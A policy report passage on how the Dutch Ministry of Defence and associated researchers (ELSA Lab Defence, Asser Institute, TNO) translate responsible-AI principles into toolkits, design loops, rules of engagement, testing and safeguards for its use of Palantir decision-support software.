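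The dimensions omit an important factor, the presence of civilians, so a tank battle in an empty desert and an assault on a crowded city fall into the same box (land, offensive kinetic, high-intensity warfare). The difference could come up in the discussions, but then most of the analysis would happen there and the 75 boxes would serve mainly to sort the cases.

Meerveld and Lindelauf do not mention the lab in the note or suggest that the framework came from it. They introduce themselves as the coordinator and the head of the ministry's Data Science Center of Excellence, both with ties to Tilburg University. The British foreign office funded the series of notes. The journal article that introduced the framework, *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain*, appeared in October 2025. The ministers listed the data science centre and the lab as separate examples of Dutch expertise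 in their December letter. The framework belongs with the centre, and its only visible tie to the lab is that Lindelauf is a member.

Its influence on the commission is also uncertain. The commission's report recommends incident reporting, but it cites a different expert's policy note for that point.

### The lab's toolkit and the Geneva exchanges

There is much stronger evidence that the Compliance Risk Framework and Toolkit is the lab's own work. After the UN exchanges of June 2026, the Asser Institute (2026) wrote that Kwik and Bo had developed it as part of the ELSA Lab Defence project, as a method for evaluating whether military AI systems are legally acceptable. It was still "forthcoming" on 1 July. Kwik's post is attached to the lab, according to the Asser Institute's *Dr Jonathan Kwik*, which also lists a 2025 paper that Kwik wrote with van Diggelen, the lab's leader, on how the characteristics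 of the military domain affect AI applications.

In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, Kwik (2026) presented what appears to be the same toolkit to military lawyers in Brussels on 25 June. The slides do not use the full name, but they link to an Asser web address for the lab. Kwik began with two problems. First, humanitarian law is abstract and AI systems are technically complicated, so developers struggle to turn the law into specifications, and lawyers may overlook technical factors. Second, the law's application depends on context. Kwik asked whether a system that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians would still be unlawful if an army used it in a desert.

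The toolkit has four parts. The first sets out the norms, including distinction and the limits on civilian harm. The second identifies the variables that matter for complying with them, grouped under headings such as environment, effects, safety and development. One variable is the delay between a system's impact and when its users can notice it. The third part explains how to evaluate each variable, and the fourth explains how the variables relate to one another. Some trade off against each other, some complement each other, and others form dangerous or "critically dangerous" combinations. For instance, a long delay before users notice an error would presumably matter far more in a town than on an empty plain.

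A developer can use the same variables to anticipate what a customer will require, a buyer to decide what to test and what limits to set for operators, and a commander to judge whether to use the system on a given day. Kwik's list includes the presence of civilians as a contextual factor, which addresses the weakness in the MARC framework. It also requires much more information, some of which a commander may not have.

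Kwik planned to launch the toolkit with open access in the last quarter of 2026, but by early December there was no sign of an announcement. In Brussels, Kwik was still requesting feedback on the toolkit and asking whether "MOD", probably the Belgian ministry of defence, might want to use it.

The Geneva exchanges were an activity of the Asser Institute, since Bo and Woodcock took part as its researchers. The exchanges were about decision-support systems. Woodcock's doctoral research found that relying on AI can gradually change how commanders make legal assessments, because it affects what they know about a situation and may remove moments when they would have stopped to verify a target. Bo discussed Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began by using AI to analyse drone footage. If an officer trusts a mistaken recommendation and civilians die, a prosecutor may struggle to prove the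 intent or knowledge that a war crime requires.

They want states to look beyond targeting, for example at AI that analyses threats and so influences the decision to go to war. They also want states to clarify what extra precautions using such systems requires and what responsibility companies bear. These proposals overlap closely with the lab's research on human control and liability, which the ministers praised, but Asser credits the lab only with the toolkit.

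### Can the lab be independent?

The lab's funding somewhat supports its aim of advising independently. Mondai notes that an independent committee of the Dutch Research Council chose the project. The lab therefore does not depend on a consultancy contract that the ministry could cancel if it disliked a conclusion.

The lab's governance is less reassuring, because the ministry is both a partner and the intended customer. The ministers now also mention the lab when they explain Dutch influence abroad, which gives the government a reason to want the lab's research to look good. Even the publication they cite comes from NL AIC, which has close ties to the ministry. Atos' *AI in een nieuwe werkelijkheid*, an interview that seems to date from around 2021, introduces Geert Kuiper as both the ministry's director of strategy and knowledge and the chair of NL AIC's defence working group. Kuiper may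 have left that position by 2025, but NL AIC can hardly count as an outside judge of the lab.

In a January 2025 letter, the government argued for more cooperation of this kind, writing that Dutch research can strengthen the armed forces and industry and so contribute to deterrence (Tweede Kamer, 2025). It described the war in Ukraine as a turning point. According to NL AIC, the ministry has also said it wants an open discussion with society about military AI, in which the ELSA Labs can play an important role. In *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*, an earlier paper they co-wrote, Lindelauf and Meerveld argue that the debate concentrates too much on lethal autonomous weapons and ignores how AI could improve decisions throughout military planning. If they are right, a lab that only looked for reasons to refuse AI would give poor advice.

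The usual worry about such arrangements is that ethical principles and workshops never change purchasing decisions. *Techno-legal tinkering in war AI decision-support systems and international humanitarian law* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Asser Institute, raises a subtler worry. It describes how armed forces keep modifying and retraining their AI models, and how this process shapes legal norms. The promise of gradual improvement can then hide more basic problems. A compliance toolkit could become part of this process if a ministry used it to find the conditions under which almost any system is acceptable, and never to reject one.

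The thesis and the warnings in Geneva are also evidence that working with the ministry has not silenced Asser's researchers. But they made these criticisms as academics, and the lab's independence depends on what it can say as an adviser. A published case of the lab advising against a system the ministry wanted would be better evidence of its independence than its funding is. Releasing the toolkit publicly would also help, because members of parliament and outside lawyers could then question the ministry about the risks its own advisers are supposed to check.

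## How does the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy apply these principles?

The Dutch Ministry of Defence published its first strategy for data science and AI in 2023. The ministry accepts human control, respect for the law and explainability in the strategy, but leaves much of what they require to be worked out later. Researchers at TNO and in the ELSA Lab Defence have gone further by showing how a principle can become a design requirement or an order to soldiers. The hardest current test of these principles is the ministry's use of decision-support software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The safeguards the ministry has announced protect Dutch data but do not address human judgement.

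### The 2023–2027 strategy

The Ministry of Defence's main aim in its *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027* is "information-driven" operations, which means using information faster and better than an opponent. By 2027 the ministry wanted skilled staff, technology that connects headquarters with troops in the field, and responsible use of AI in offices and operations. It chose five areas of application.

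| Area | What the ministry wants AI to do |
|---|---|
| Unmanned autonomous systems | Move supplies and support medical care near the front, collect data in hostile terrain, recognise and track threats |
| Decision support and intelligence | Combine data from aircraft, vehicles and open sources, and compare scenarios |
| Logistics and maintenance | Predict wear from terrain, weather and use, and plan spare parts |
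| Business operations | Automate paperwork, predict staff shortages, adapt training |
| Safety | Find the causes of accidents and other risks to the ministry's own staff |

Four lines of action support all five areas: rules for managing data, better information technology, investment in knowledge and skills, and new working methods. Most of this would suit any large organisation. Human control over force is an issue mainly in the first two areas.

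For unmanned systems, the ministry says people remain responsible for setting the mission's goals and the ethical and legal limits. It does not require a person to approve each shot. It says defensive systems such as the Patriot air-defence missile and the Goalkeeper, a ship's gun against incoming missiles, are becoming more important because people increasingly cannot react fast enough. The ministry supports an international ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law, and regulation of other weapons with autonomous features.

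For decision support, the strategy notes a broad consensus that critical decisions should not be left to AI alone. But the ministry expects AI to contribute mainly to the first three steps of the military cycle "observe, orient, decide, act", which include the decision itself. It also expects some applications to prescribe actions, not just advise. It admits that trust in data may clash with a commander's intuition and experience while commanders have less time to decide. Its remedies are training, so that users can interpret results and cope with uncertainty, and a procedure for reporting errors and unwanted effects.

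The ministry lists "meaningful human control" and "responsible design" as questions that need working out. It promises standards for auditing algorithms, guidelines for documenting how they work and what choices their makers made, and a system for verification, validation and accreditation. Suppliers must let the ministry export its data, so that it does not become locked in to one company.

When the ministers sent the strategy to parliament in June 2023, they reported that the ministry already had a policy on algorithms and was setting up oversight with its data protection officer and security authority (Ministerie van Defensie, *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie*, 2023). They also named the applicable law, including the constitution, human rights, international humanitarian law and European data protection rules. Outsiders cannot easily check later progress, because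 the milestones are in a separate roadmap that the ministry left out of the publication.

In the strategy, the ministry mentions the Dutch Research Agenda, which funds the ELSA Lab Defence, but not the lab itself. Under international cooperation, it writes that the first REAIM summit created a large network of governments, companies and research institutes, which the ministry will use for new initiatives.

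### What changed after the summit in The Hague

Officials had a draft of the strategy ready in October 2022, four months before the summit. They updated it in response to the minister's comments and the summit, according to an internal note of 17 May 2023 from the Ministerie van Defensie, also titled *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027*. They moved important themes forward, revised the passages on legal and policy frameworks for responsible military AI, and brought the overview of partners up to date. After another briefing in April, they made small changes to the foreword and replaced some photographs.

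Besides the summit, a January 2023 report by the Brouwer Commission influenced the revision. It examined the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, an army experiment with information-driven operations, and stressed the need to obey the law and develop further legal and ethical frameworks. The officials noted that the revised text fitted this report better. They did not list the sentences they had changed, so it is unclear whether the Call to Action affected the wording on human control.

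The same officials wrote that the strategy overlapped with REAIM in substance but otherwise had no relation to the summit's follow-up. They advised sending it to parliament before the letter on REAIM. The summit thus helped to update the strategy, but the ministry did not plan it to carry out the summit's commitments.

### The 2025 strategies: more money and less waiting

Two later documents, the Digital Transformation Strategy and the Defence Strategy for Industry and Innovation 2025–2029, put more weight on speed and on Dutch and European industry. Gijs Tuinman, then state secretary for defence, explained the change to members of parliament on 28 January 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2026). He said the ministry used to discuss digitalisation as a matter of running the organisation and controlling costs, and now treated it as part of combat power. The digital strategy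 was meant to give soldiers an advantage and make it easier to work with allies.

The ministry had set aside €1.2 billion for the industry and innovation strategy, which covers autonomy and other fields such as space and smart materials. Tuinman also mentioned €35 million for fundamental research through the Dutch Research Council and a €100 million fund for young companies whose products have civilian and military uses, but none of the three sums is for AI alone.

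Tuinman said the ministry now makes 94% of its purchases outside the European procurement framework, which saves 18 to 22 months on very large projects. Buyers who used to spend 22 months on a market survey were now told to take a week. The 2023 strategy had already called for faster innovation, but on a much smaller scale. Assaad's warning about hurried procurement applies here too, because a ministry that buys faster has to do more of its checking between purchase and use.

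### Turning a principle into a design

The strategy left open how to make human control "meaningful". *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, proposes a method for doing so. It starts from two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven formulated in 2018. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who deploy it. The second, "tracing", requires that investigators be able to trace any outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system.

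The TNO researchers spread this control over four feedback loops, called governance, design, development and operation. Governance is the slowest loop and sets limits for the others, but people can revise the rules based on experience from the faster loops.

Their example is a military base in a city. For months, suicide attackers have driven cars full of explosives at the gate, disguised as ordinary traffic. The commander approves remotely activated guns that can stop a light vehicle within a fixed zone once a human guard gives the order. The guns might hit bystanders, and the guard might misidentify a car. The researchers describe the process only briefly, but with the methods they list elsewhere, a requirement to protect bystanders could pass through the loops like this:

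1. **Governance:** Lawyers review the weapon before anyone uses it. They can restrict where it may operate. A ban on use in cities, one of the researchers' examples of such a restriction, would rule out this deployment altogether.
2. **Design:** The review leads to requirements for the guard's screen and for what the guns do automatically when something fails. Designers can also change the surroundings, for instance with a fence that keeps people out of the zone.
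3. **Development:** Engineers choose training images of hostile vehicles. They verify that the system meets its specifications and validate that it behaves as intended. If the design leaves a moral question open, such as how much risk to a bystander is acceptable, they should send it back and not settle it themselves.
4. **Operation:** The unit sets the firing zone and trains its guards. A guard then decides whether to order the guns to fire.
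5. **Feedback:** The unit records incidents and practical experience. Trainers use these to improve the guards' instruction, designers to change the screen, and policymakers to make the original rule more precise.

A guard at the gate has only seconds to act, so most of the control has to come earlier. The same is true of the method as a whole. Of the 15 methods and functions the researchers list, 11 take more than a day to influence the system's behaviour and only two work within ten seconds. This is realistic about fast weapons but risky, because the method sets no minimum for what a person must be able to do at the moment of firing. An army could point to careful reviews and training as "human control" over a gun that nobody can stop in time.

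The researchers also point out that hardly any methods exist for configuring a system just before a mission. They add that outside experts may fear losing their independence if they take part, and that it is unclear how to involve citizens of the area where a mission takes place. People also find it hard to put their values into words, because they often judge right and wrong by emotion first. The researchers were still working out realistic cases to test the method, so the gate example illustrates the method but does not prove that it works.

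Van Diggelen, who leads the lab, is one of the seven researchers. They link to the lab's website in a note and expect the Dutch ELSA Labs to add to their list of methods, but they do not credit the lab. The work is best described as TNO research on the same problem.

### Turning a principle into an order

The ELSA Lab Defence and the Asser Institute's DILEMA project organised a workshop on rules of engagement. On 6 and 7 November 2024, Berenice Boutin and Jonathan Kwik brought together fifteen soldiers, technical specialists and researchers from different countries to draft rules for the use of AI in a fictional case, according to the Asser Institute's *Rules of engagement for military artificial intelligence* (2024).

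The Asser Institute's *DILEMA-ELSA Lab Workshop on Rules of Engagement for Military AI* (2024) set out the organisers' reasons before the event. Many operators and commanders lack the background to understand a technical report on a system's weaknesses, but they can follow a short instruction. Rules of engagement also let a senior authority forbid a system in certain circumstances. The authority might do so because the system is untested in those circumstances and could strike indiscriminately, because operators under pressure would accept its advice too easily, or because relying on it would turn public opinion against the mission.

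The experts considered whether traditional numbered rules of engagement could include instructions about AI, and how the authorities who issue them could turn technical details into clear guidance. They concluded that these rules remain fundamental but that AI may be too complex and unpredictable to control with them alone, according to the resulting policy brief, *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The brief recommends separate directives for AI, adapted to the context and drawing on several kinds of military document. Commanders would also need thorough risk assessments and operators would need continuing training, according to the Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* (2025).

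For example, a hypothetical rule of engagement might allow a unit to use target-recognition software in one valley. A directive could add that the software has been tested only in daylight, that a second soldier must check every match, and that the unit must stop using the software after an update until someone retests it. These instructions give a soldier much more specific guidance than "maintain human control".

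*Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at the US military academy West Point, is more optimistic. It calls rules of engagement "a well-suited tool" for regulating military AI because they already translate political aims and legal requirements into operations. The workshop's experts would agree that this translation is needed, but they doubt that one type of order can hold all the detail. Their doubt is reasonable, because the main attraction of such a rule is that it is short, and listing every condition would make it long.

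A closed workshop can show whether experts are able to write such directives, but not whether tired soldiers would follow them. Even a perfect directive cannot fix a badly trained model. The organisers recognised this when they asked the experts which risks would need other solutions.

### What the ministry says about testing

Directives like these only work if the army knows in which situations a system is reliable. The ministry promised a system for verification, validation and accreditation in 2023. Three years later, the government answered questions from two members of D66, a social-liberal party, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Jagtenberg en El Boujdaini* (2026). It wrote that the ministry was working on acquiring AI responsibly and investigating how to verify and validate military AI for safe use, so the ministry was apparently still looking for a method.

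According to the answers, the ministry will take technical measures to validate its models' output before it uses the models in operations, for example by running them in a simulation. Most training data comes from the ministry itself. Suitable military data is scarce, so the ministry is also considering synthetic data, which software generates. The government did not explain what makes an acquisition responsible, how well a system must perform in a test or who can reject it.

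Members of parliament had asked for such details in the January debate. Van Lanschot of the Christian Democrats asked how the ministry monitors its use of AI and checks it against humanitarian law. Minister Brekelmans answered by arguing for diplomacy. He said that there are no specific international rules on military AI and that common principles would allow states to hold others to account. He did not describe any monitoring inside the ministry, although his predecessor had reported in 2023 that it was being set up.

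Erkens of the VVD, a conservative-liberal party, worried instead that the Netherlands might be holding back its own companies. Russia and Ukraine already use AI to guide munitions in the last phase of flight. Brekelmans replied that Dutch companies currently face no more specific legislation than the country's opponents do, and that new rules must not make the armed forces fall behind.

Tuinman told the committee that there is always a human brain somewhere behind an unmanned system, but that defenders against drones no longer have time to select the right target themselves. Both statements can be true if people make their decisions in advance, as in the TNO researchers' example. Good testing then matters even more, because nobody can correct a mistake during the attack.

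### The Palantir plan

In the January debate, Belhirch of D66 objected that Palantir is closely tied to the American government and that its software also supports deportations by the US immigration service. Belhirch asked who owns the Dutch data and analyses, whether the ministry could stop using Palantir if access was threatened, and how it weighed using the software against human rights and digital sovereignty (control over one's own data and systems).

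Tuinman answered that the ministry owns both the data and the analyses and keeps them in its own data centres. He called Palantir "an open standard" and said the ministry could therefore inspect the software and keep using it even if the company or the United States stopped the updates. This was too reassuring, because an open standard makes it easier to exchange data with other programs but does not by itself let a customer maintain a supplier's product. Tuinman had also told the same committee that software is out of date after three weeks and needs updating. Neither Tuinman nor Brekelmans answered the question about Palantir and human rights.

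The subject came up again on 2 June, when Jagtenberg of D66 asked about a news report that Palantir could access the ministry's secret data. Tuinman's successor, Derk Boswijk, promised an explanation and sent it on 29 June in the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026). Boswijk called decision-support systems the backbone of every mission and acknowledged that Palantir dominates the market.

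The ministry's answer is a plan with two tracks. On the first, it will develop a European system and expects the basis to be operational around mid-2028. Boswijk had spoken to colleagues in Germany and France, and officials were also talking to Britain and Norway. On the second track, the armed forces will keep using Palantir in the meantime, with three safeguards:

- **People:** Only Palantir employees with Dutch nationality and the required security screening may access the network.
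- **Data:** All data stays under Dutch control in the ministry's own private cloud and does not move to a data centre outside the Netherlands.
- **Role:** Palantir employees take no part in operations or exercises. They can see only metadata, such as catalogue information, records of where data came from and usage statistics.

These measures address much of the objection about access to data, although even the metadata could be sensitive, since a sudden rise in the use of certain files may indicate an operation. The measures do not remove the dependence on Palantir's technology, which is why the first track matters.

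Boswijk presented the three safeguards as the way to use Palantir "responsibly". Under the REAIM documents, responsible use also requires human judgement and testing. The letter does not explain how commanders can question Palantir's advice, when they are not allowed to use it, or what errors the ministry has found. The ministry may have internal rules on all of this, but it did not offer them to parliament as safeguards.

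The Ministry of Defence's *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support Systems’*, the internal note that accompanied the draft letter, has "none" under legal considerations. That heading is standard in a memo about sending a letter, so the entry does not prove that nobody reviewed the software. Neither the note nor the letter mentions the ELSA Lab Defence, and there is no evidence that the lab advised on the plan.

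The timetable is also uncertain. In June the ministry was still studying European alternatives and working out the system's basic components. The officials wrote that the 2026 defence white paper included the investment, while Boswijk told parliament that the ministry was still working out how much it needed. The mid-2028 date applies only to the basis of the system, and the ministry will phase out Palantir gradually after that. Commanders may therefore depend on Palantir for more than two years.

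In its 2023 strategy, the ministry warned against becoming locked in to a supplier and said it should develop technology itself or with strategic partners where full control over the design and operation is important. Software that forms the backbone of every mission seems a clear example. The ministry has to renew its strategy in 2027, while Palantir is still in use, and could then set out the missing rules for commanders and the company's staff.
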